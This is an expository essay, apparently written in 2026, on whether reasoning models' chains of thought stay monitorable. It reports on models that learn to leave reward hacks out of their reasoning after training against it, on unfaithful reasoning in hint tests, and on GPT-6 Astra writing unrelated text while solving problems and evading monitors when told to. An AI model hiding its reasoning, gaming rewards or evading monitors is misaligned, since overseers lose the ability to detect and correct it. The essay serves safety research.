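Training reinforces shortcuts in both columns. When the grader is given only the code, training reinforces all four shortcuts but doesn't favour leaving them out of the chain, so the developers can still read about the shortcut and repair the tests. When the grader is given the chain, training strongly reinforces the one shortcut that nobody noticed. A grader that could recognise the shortcut in the code would penalise all four and avoid the problem.

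*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) makes a more general argument about agents that earn rewards for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, an honest attempt succeeds with probability h and a rule-breaking one with probability s. The monitor catches the violation with probability d, which costs C. Breaking the rule then pays whenever

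s − d · C > h

If h is 0.3, s is 0.9 and C is 1, a violation benefits the model as long as d, the share of violations the monitor catches, is below 60 per cent. Where the monitor relies on the chain of thought, a model can lower d just by leaving out the incriminating sentence. More training can therefore make the model less safe, because it gives the model more practice at evading the monitor.

OpenAI had seen this in an experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues described in March 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), one way the model cheated was to quit the tests early so that the program seemed to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of these cases, and one that also read its chain of thought caught 95 per cent. When the researchers penalised another model for bad thoughts, it cheated less but did not stop, and its chain of thought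 no longer mentioned the cheating.

That result is one reason leading developers mostly try to keep rewards away from the chain of thought, though this has proved difficult. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which has authors from several of these companies, says that monitorability may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

### Google's accidental experiment

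*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any model that Google released. Dragan and Popa gave it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the main passage.

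Google compared the start of training with the end on three measures:

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often terms related to reward hacking appeared | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two figures are relative changes, so if the model had used such terms 100 times at the start, it would have used them 39 times in the same number of attempts at the end. Its solutions suggested that it was cheating somewhat more, although someone who judged it by its words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

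The third figure is a share of the hacks alone. At the start, a person who read every chain of thought would have missed about one hack in nine, and by the end more than one in three. Most hacks were still visible in the chain of thought, so the penalty made it much less reliable for catching them, but not useless.

The other figures suggest that the number of hacks the model openly discussed fell by only about 10 per cent, not 61. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 89 of them discussed and 11 silent. If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, there would be 126 at the end, and a silent share of 36.4 per cent would make 46 silent and 80 discussed. The 61 per cent fall may instead reflect the model mentioning each hack fewer times, or in vaguer words, or no longer considering hacks that it didn't go on to use. The 26 per cent is also an indirect measure, since a solution can have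 features typical of hacking without being a hack.

The penalty is the most likely reason the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts. The model might instead have needed fewer words for a hack it had practised, just as a person who has used a trick a hundred times no longer thinks it through. Google has some evidence against this explanation, because in a comparable run after it had stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout. The evidence is a comparison between two small runs, but it agrees with what OpenAI had found in a deliberate experiment a year and a half earlier.

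The model learned to leave out thoughts that a person could easily have had. The finding still matters because developers usually start by reading what a model wrote when they want to know whether it has an idea nobody has had before, or a plan nobody would approve of.

### Similar accidents at Anthropic

Google's accident affected one experimental run. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety group Redwood Research, describes similar accidents in training models that Anthropic went on to use. In about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the reward function had access to the chain of thought. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than one in 10,000 of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The older Opus 4 was also affected,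 apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this kind of training.

Access to the reasoning has no effect if the reward function only extracts a number from the end of the text. But if the reward comes from a model that reads everything and judges the overall quality, an admission of cheating could easily lower it. The damage could also extend beyond the 8 per cent, because a model can carry a habit from one task to another. According to a passage quoted in a comment under the post, the larger error affected only three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Comparing the model's openness in those areas with its openness elsewhere could reveal a local effect, but it would miss any habit that had spread.

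One of the post's authors doubts that the accidents did most of the harm. He guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but mainly in other ways. Claude does not strongly separate thinking from answering, and sometimes thinks in the answer. Developers grade answers, so a model that learns to keep embarrassing thoughts out of its answers may also keep them out of its chain of thought. The example reasoning that Anthropic uses to start a model off may also leave out steps. He calls all this a guess. If he is right, hiding the chain of thought from the grader gives only partial protection.

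The post distinguishes a model's tendency to write down its thoughts from its need to do so. A penalty probably reduces mainly the tendency, so it would do the most damage when the bad idea is simple. A model that can find a shortcut without written working can easily leave it out of the text, but one that needs two pages of working to find it has to write something.

Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic could easily have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. The error affected 8 per cent of inputs, so the chance of finding no chain of thought in any of the 100 was about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller error. To catch that one, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood also says that Anthropic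 relied little on the chain of thought in its case that the models were safe, so protecting it had not been a priority.

### The hint test

Rewarding only the answer removes the direct pressure to hide things, but it doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought reflects what led to the answer. STaR's filter had already kept a good deal of reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measured faithfulness by asking models a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was presumably the reason, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. One of the more troubling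 hints told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and gave it the answer found there. Claude disclosed that hint 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

The researchers then tested whether more reinforcement learning would help by training Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems. They expected a model that has to rely on its chain of thought to write a more faithful one. Faithfulness at first rose by 63 per cent in relative terms on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, but as training continued it levelled off at 28 per cent on the first set and 20 per cent on the second.

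In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer. They left out the hint even though their reasoning was not penalised, whereas the model in Google's comparison run kept writing about its hacks. The difference may be that fooling a set of tests usually requires a plan, while copying a hinted letter requires no thought.

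*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* argues that rewards can favour this kind of made-up argument even if they never evaluate the reasoning. Suppose a model sometimes reasons that a rule forbids a shortcut and sometimes that the rule doesn't apply in this case. If it acts on its conclusion, the second line of reasoning leads it to take the shortcut and earn more reward, so training makes that reasoning more common. The model learns to reach whichever conclusion earns more reward, even though nobody has rewarded it for fooling a reader.

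The hint test covers only questions that a model can often answer without much working, and only one thing that the chain of thought might omit. A model can fail to mention a professor's opinion and still write out all its arithmetic. The two models are also old, so the percentages may not describe current ones. The levelling off is the more lasting finding, because it is evidence against the hope that enough training on hard problems would by itself make reasoning faithful.

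### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Whether the model uses its chain of thought at all is a more basic question than whether the chain of thought is complete. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured this in two ways on small Qwen and Llama models they trained with RLVR, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

For the first, they cut the chain off after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the result with what it would have said after the full chain. If pₖ is the probability of the final answer after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T of them, the causal importance of the reasoning is

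CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 if they are equal and can't exceed 0.69. Suppose a model ends up 95 per cent sure of its answer. If it was equally sure before writing a word, and stayed so, CIR is 0 and the chain made no difference. If it was 10 per cent sure for the first nine-tenths of the chain and then jumped to 95, CIR is about 0.39.

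The other measure is sufficiency. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once from the chain alone. If the two replies agree, the chain counts as sufficient. The test is lenient, since a chain can pass with several steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 puzzles, meaning the model's answer was more or less fixed before it started to reason. They suspected that the model didn't need to reason on these puzzles, and checked by training copies to answer immediately. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, the copies did about as well as the models that wrote out their reasoning. On the other puzzles,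 the models that reasoned scored 18 percentage points higher.

This fits the argument that a Transformer has to write down a long series of dependent steps, because many of the puzzles were apparently short enough to solve without writing. Rising accuracy is also weak evidence about the text that comes before the answer, since both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Anthropic's early rise in faithfulness may fit the same pattern, with the chain of thought becoming more informative while the model learns something it needs the chain for. But the two studies measured different things, since a chain can be essential to the answer and still leave out the hint.

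Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For one, they took eight puzzles on which both measures had been close to zero, had OpenAI's o3-mini write explanations as if for a student, and fine-tuned the model on a few of these before RLVR. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. On a puzzle about flipping and cropping a grid of numbers, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation instead of describing the operations in general terms.

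The second remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into the chain, so the researchers also scored the chains with every paraphrase of the question removed, and still found an improvement. These results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, on puzzles that often required little reasoning, so they can't show how common idle reasoning is in large models working on hard problems.

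### Rewarding informative reasoning

The second remedy grades the chain of thought, which seemed unwise after Google's accident. But Google's penalty discouraged the model from admitting to something, whereas Yu and colleagues rewarded chains for containing more of what led to the answer, whether or not a reader would approve of it.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take this idea further. With Christos Louizos and David Krueger, they propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For chain of thought c, output y and problem x, it is

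E[ log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x) ]

If an output has a probability of 1 in 8 given the problem alone, and 1 in 2 given the problem and the chain, the chain has made the output four times as probable, which is 2 bits of information. A chain that fits every output equally well provides no information. The method needs no examples of bad behaviour and no monitor to catch it, so there is no monitor for the model to learn to evade.

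They tested it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had been trained against a monitor, much as in Google's run, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. The extra stage made all three easier to monitor. In models that had not been altered this way, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain of thought and made answers depend more on that chain.

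The recovery after training against a monitor is the most encouraging result, because it suggests that a developer who discovers an accident like Google's might be able to undo some of the harm. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without being faithful. In the hint test, a model that invents an argument for option C and then answers C has written reasoning that predicts its answer perfectly but leaves out the hint. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether people can read the text. A private code that always meant "C" would in principle score as well as a clear English sentence, so the method does not by itself prevent the drift in vocabulary seen in o3. And a model whose reasoning researchers have spoiled in a known way may be easier to repair than one whose reasoning became less open gradually, over a long run with many different rewards.

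## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written down

Until 2026, safety researchers had a structural reason to expect a model's longest reasoning to appear in its chain of thought. A Transformer is a stack of layers that run in a fixed order, once for each token. A layer can use the results of the layers below it, for the current token and all earlier ones. But a higher layer's results can reach a lower layer only through the token the model writes and reads back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) therefore described the written text as the model's working memory for hard problems. It argued that people should be able to follow this text by default, because models learn their language from human writing.

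OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report for the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chains of thought are shorter and less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can solve much harder problems than Sol could without writing anything first, and has far more control over what it does write. OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much of this comes from a change in the model's design.

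### Running the same layers again

Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation where each step depends on the one before. If the model has to answer immediately, it can do at most 100 steps. Each token it writes before answering carries a result back to the bottom layer, so 1,000 tokens allow about 100,000 steps.

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token. If it has 100 layers and the middle 50 run three times, every token passes through 25 + 150 + 25 = 200 layers. The extra steps happen in the network's activations and do not appear in the text.

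A model that reasoned entirely in its activations would go much further, repeatedly feeding the activations from its top layer back into the bottom one and writing nothing until it had finished. Each round could also pass on more information than a token can. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a layer's activations are typically thousands of numbers.

| Design | Longest calculation with nothing written | With 1,000 tokens written |
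|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, each run once | 100 steps | about 100,000 steps |
| 100 layers, the middle 50 run three times | 200 steps | about 200,000 steps |
| Activations fed back for 1,000 rounds | about 100,000 steps | no text needed |

In the second design, the model still has to write out a long calculation, though it needs about half as many tokens. In the third, it doesn't have to write out any of the calculation.

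The Information reported on 1 September, two days before the release, that Astra used recurrent depth. TechCrunch's account, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), describes the use as limited. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until the chain of thought was useless for monitoring. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thought the natural next step was a model that reasons almost entirely in its activations.

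Pachocki replied for OpenAI that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a token in Astra would pass through at most 200. That rules out anything like the third row of the table. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper and then at OpenAI, also attributed the loss of monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture.

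The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka takes a similar view in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). He argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens.

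These replies don't resolve Shlegeris and Greenblatt's worry, because it is mainly about later models. The 2025 paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, had already listed designs that reason in activations among the threats to monitorability. It also recommended that developers test for monitorability and publish the results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the European Union's code of practice has developers file such results with the EU's AI Office.

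### Half an hour of mathematics without working

Britain's AISI tested how much Astra could do without a chain of thought. It gave the model competition mathematics problems to answer immediately and estimated its time horizon, which is roughly how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

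The institute warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If some of the problems or their solutions were in the training text, Astra could have recalled answers that it seemed to work out. Suppose it recalled the answers to a third of the half-hour problems and could solve only a quarter of the rest. It would then answer half of them correctly (one third plus one sixth), which is the success rate that defines the time horizon, but its real horizon would be well below 30 minutes. The institute also had little time for its tests.

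Even an accurate figure would not measure how many steps Astra performs without writing them down. A person may spend twenty of the thirty minutes looking for the right idea, while a network that recognises the type of problem may find it immediately. So a horizon nearly nine times as long doesn't require nine times the depth, and it doesn't show how much recurrent depth contributed.

OpenAI's own tests used tasks on which models sometimes do something undesirable, and checked whether a monitor could detect this by reading only the chain of thought. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol in most of the tests. The difference was largest at medium reasoning effort, where Astra's chains were much shorter and more of them were nearly or completely empty. Most of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length. On a few tests, including one about destructive actions,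 Astra's longer chains were still somewhat less faithful or harder to read.

These results support Raschka's point that brevity explains a good deal. They also fit *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, which found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But a chain may be short because the model avoided dead ends that a weaker one writes out, in which case the reader loses little, or because it took the same steps without writing them. AISI's test suggests that Astra can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI concludes that Astra seems to have less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words.

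The text that remains is also more compressed. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning but found more phrases with no clear meaning, though it expects some of them would make sense in context. An empty chain, unlike o3's odd vocabulary, leaves no text to interpret.

### Writing one thing while working out another

A model with enough control over its chain of thought could fill it with harmless text. OpenAI studied this kind of control in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026). The test pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

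Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. They often wrote in the chain itself that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. OpenAI concluded that this control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, though it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

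Six months later, OpenAI reported these scores for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI's version of the test gave higher figures, 48 per cent for Sol and 93 per cent for Astra.

One instruction was to alternate capital and small letters throughout the chain of thought. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain discussing whether to comply, and did not comply. Astra alternated the letters from the first word while working through a physics problem, and got the answer right. Another prompt was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol both discussed the instruction and then named William Clark, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by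 the window, and then gave the correct answer.

The jump from 1.7 to 60.9 per cent may come from a smaller change in how reliably the model follows the instruction in each sentence. Suppose a 1,000-token chain has 50 sentences, and the model has to follow the instruction in all of them. If it succeeds in each sentence 92 per cent of the time, it completes the whole chain correctly about 1.5 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per sentence, that rises to about 61 per cent. The same compounding made long calculations possible in the experiments on invented tasks. Real failures are less independent than this calculation assumes, since GPT-5.5 often broke the instruction in its first sentence by mentioning it.

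Astra is not the first model with such control. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than every current model, and that nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when Google released it. Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's, so low scores for one company's models were never good evidence about other companies' models.

Following an instruction is also different from hiding something. OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade monitors when told to. Astra was much better than Sol at leaving revealing thoughts out of the text, but OpenAI found no sign that it could disguise reasoning it needed to write down.

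### What each part of development contributes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines where these changes come from. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it controls one. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect, but based on both it expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

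A plausible explanation for the finding on pretraining is that web text often gives a result without any working. If a page about Emily's fruit goes straight from the question to "each apple costs $3", a model that gives the 3 a probability of 90 per cent instead of 30 has a lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. On a problem it has never seen, the model can achieve this only by doing the arithmetic inside the network. The list of products followed by their prime factors, from the argument that prediction has no human ceiling, is an extreme case. Next-token training has always rewarded calculation without written working, and larger models are now good enough at it for this to matter.

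draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts how much the finished model can do without writing. The post asks all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. It also argues that architectural changes such as Astra's reported loops can add to the effect. A correlation can't separate better prediction from whatever else improved between one model and the next. But OpenAI's finding about architecture does give some support to people who doubted in September that recurrent depth hardly mattered. A small amount of recurrence may have had a small effect on Astra, and a larger amount could still have a large one.

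OpenAI's November finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March. Korbak had noticed the change by September. He wrote that control had been increasing during OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

Chain length may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually makes chains longer, as it did with R1-Zero, and a longer chain gives a model more chances to break a rule. A model that follows a rule in 95 per cent of sentences will follow it throughout a 10-sentence chain 60 per cent of the time, but throughout a 100-sentence chain only 0.6 per cent of the time. The Olmo model's tenfold drop could therefore have happened even if the model controlled individual sentences as well as before.

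The Olmo run also differed from commercial training in that it practised only mathematics, where nothing rewards a model for writing in a prescribed way. A commercial model also practises following instructions, using tools and working with other agents. If it learns to keep its messages to a required format, the habit may carry over to its chain of thought, because the same parameters produce both. This is only a guess, but it would explain why a result from a small mathematics model did not predict what happened in Astra. It would also mean that a developer could increase control without ever rewarding or penalising the chain of thought itself, whereas Google's accidental penalty applied to it directly.

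*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), by researchers at AISI, describes the same trend from outside the companies. While testing unreleased models, AISI has tracked the properties that make them monitorable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned about this in May.

### Three causes and some possible remedies

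Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought "is progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons.

The first is that models now reason in more complicated settings than o1-preview did, talking to people and other AIs and using tools while they reason. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. The third is that better pretraining has made them much smarter when they don't write out any reasoning.

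The third reason is the hardest to address. A company can keep its graders from seeing the chain of thought, and it might find out which part of its training increases control. But it is unlikely to make its base models worse at prediction, because better prediction is a large part of what makes them more capable.

Pachocki still hopes to reverse some of the decline. He wants to better understand how training objectives affect one another and how they interact with the ways a model can use computation on a problem. He also proposes training monitors that use the network's activations as well as its text. Until such methods work, he expects limited confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

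*Monitoring Monitorability* suggests some more immediate measures. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasons briefly, although it costs more to run. A developer can also ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the chain of thought behind its replies. Bakker and Anwar propose rewarding chains of thought for being informative about the answer.

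These measures all make a model write more, which can restore its tendency to think in text but can't make it need to. If Astra can solve a problem in a single pass, a full page of working may be just a justification written afterwards. Monitors that read activations would avoid this difficulty if researchers could get them to work.

### Judging thoughts that nobody can read

The earlier cases gave readers something to inspect. Mathematicians could study the new code in the Unique Games proof, and Apollo's researchers could work out who the "watchers" were. But when Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and then named the right official, its prose was perfectly human and had nothing to do with how it found the answer. Astra never wrote down the reasoning it used, so readers can't tell from the text whether that reasoning was human.

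Reasoning that a model does not write down may still be ordinary. Astra probably only remembered a name in that example. When it solves a competition problem without writing out its working, it may be using the standard method, a shortcut that a good student would recognise, or a method that is in no mathematics book. Next-token training rewards a correct prediction whichever method the network used. Much of the ability to solve problems this way apparently comes from learning to predict human text, so a model could have unfamiliar ways of thinking even if reinforcement learning had done little more than sharpen that ability.

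For now, a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down. People can solve the problems in AISI's test, and the hardest ones Astra can manage without writing out its reasoning take them about half an hour. By contrast, the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May wrote hundreds of pages of working. Models will still have to write out arguments of that length as long as the depth of each forward pass stays near its present level. The text is more likely to omit individual steps, which may include the one that produced the main idea.

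There is one precedent for studying reasoning that a program never wrote down. Schut and colleagues found teachable concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, which has no chain of thought. Their method compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose during its search with lines it rejected. A language model that answers in one pass produces no rejected alternatives, so researchers can't make the same comparison.
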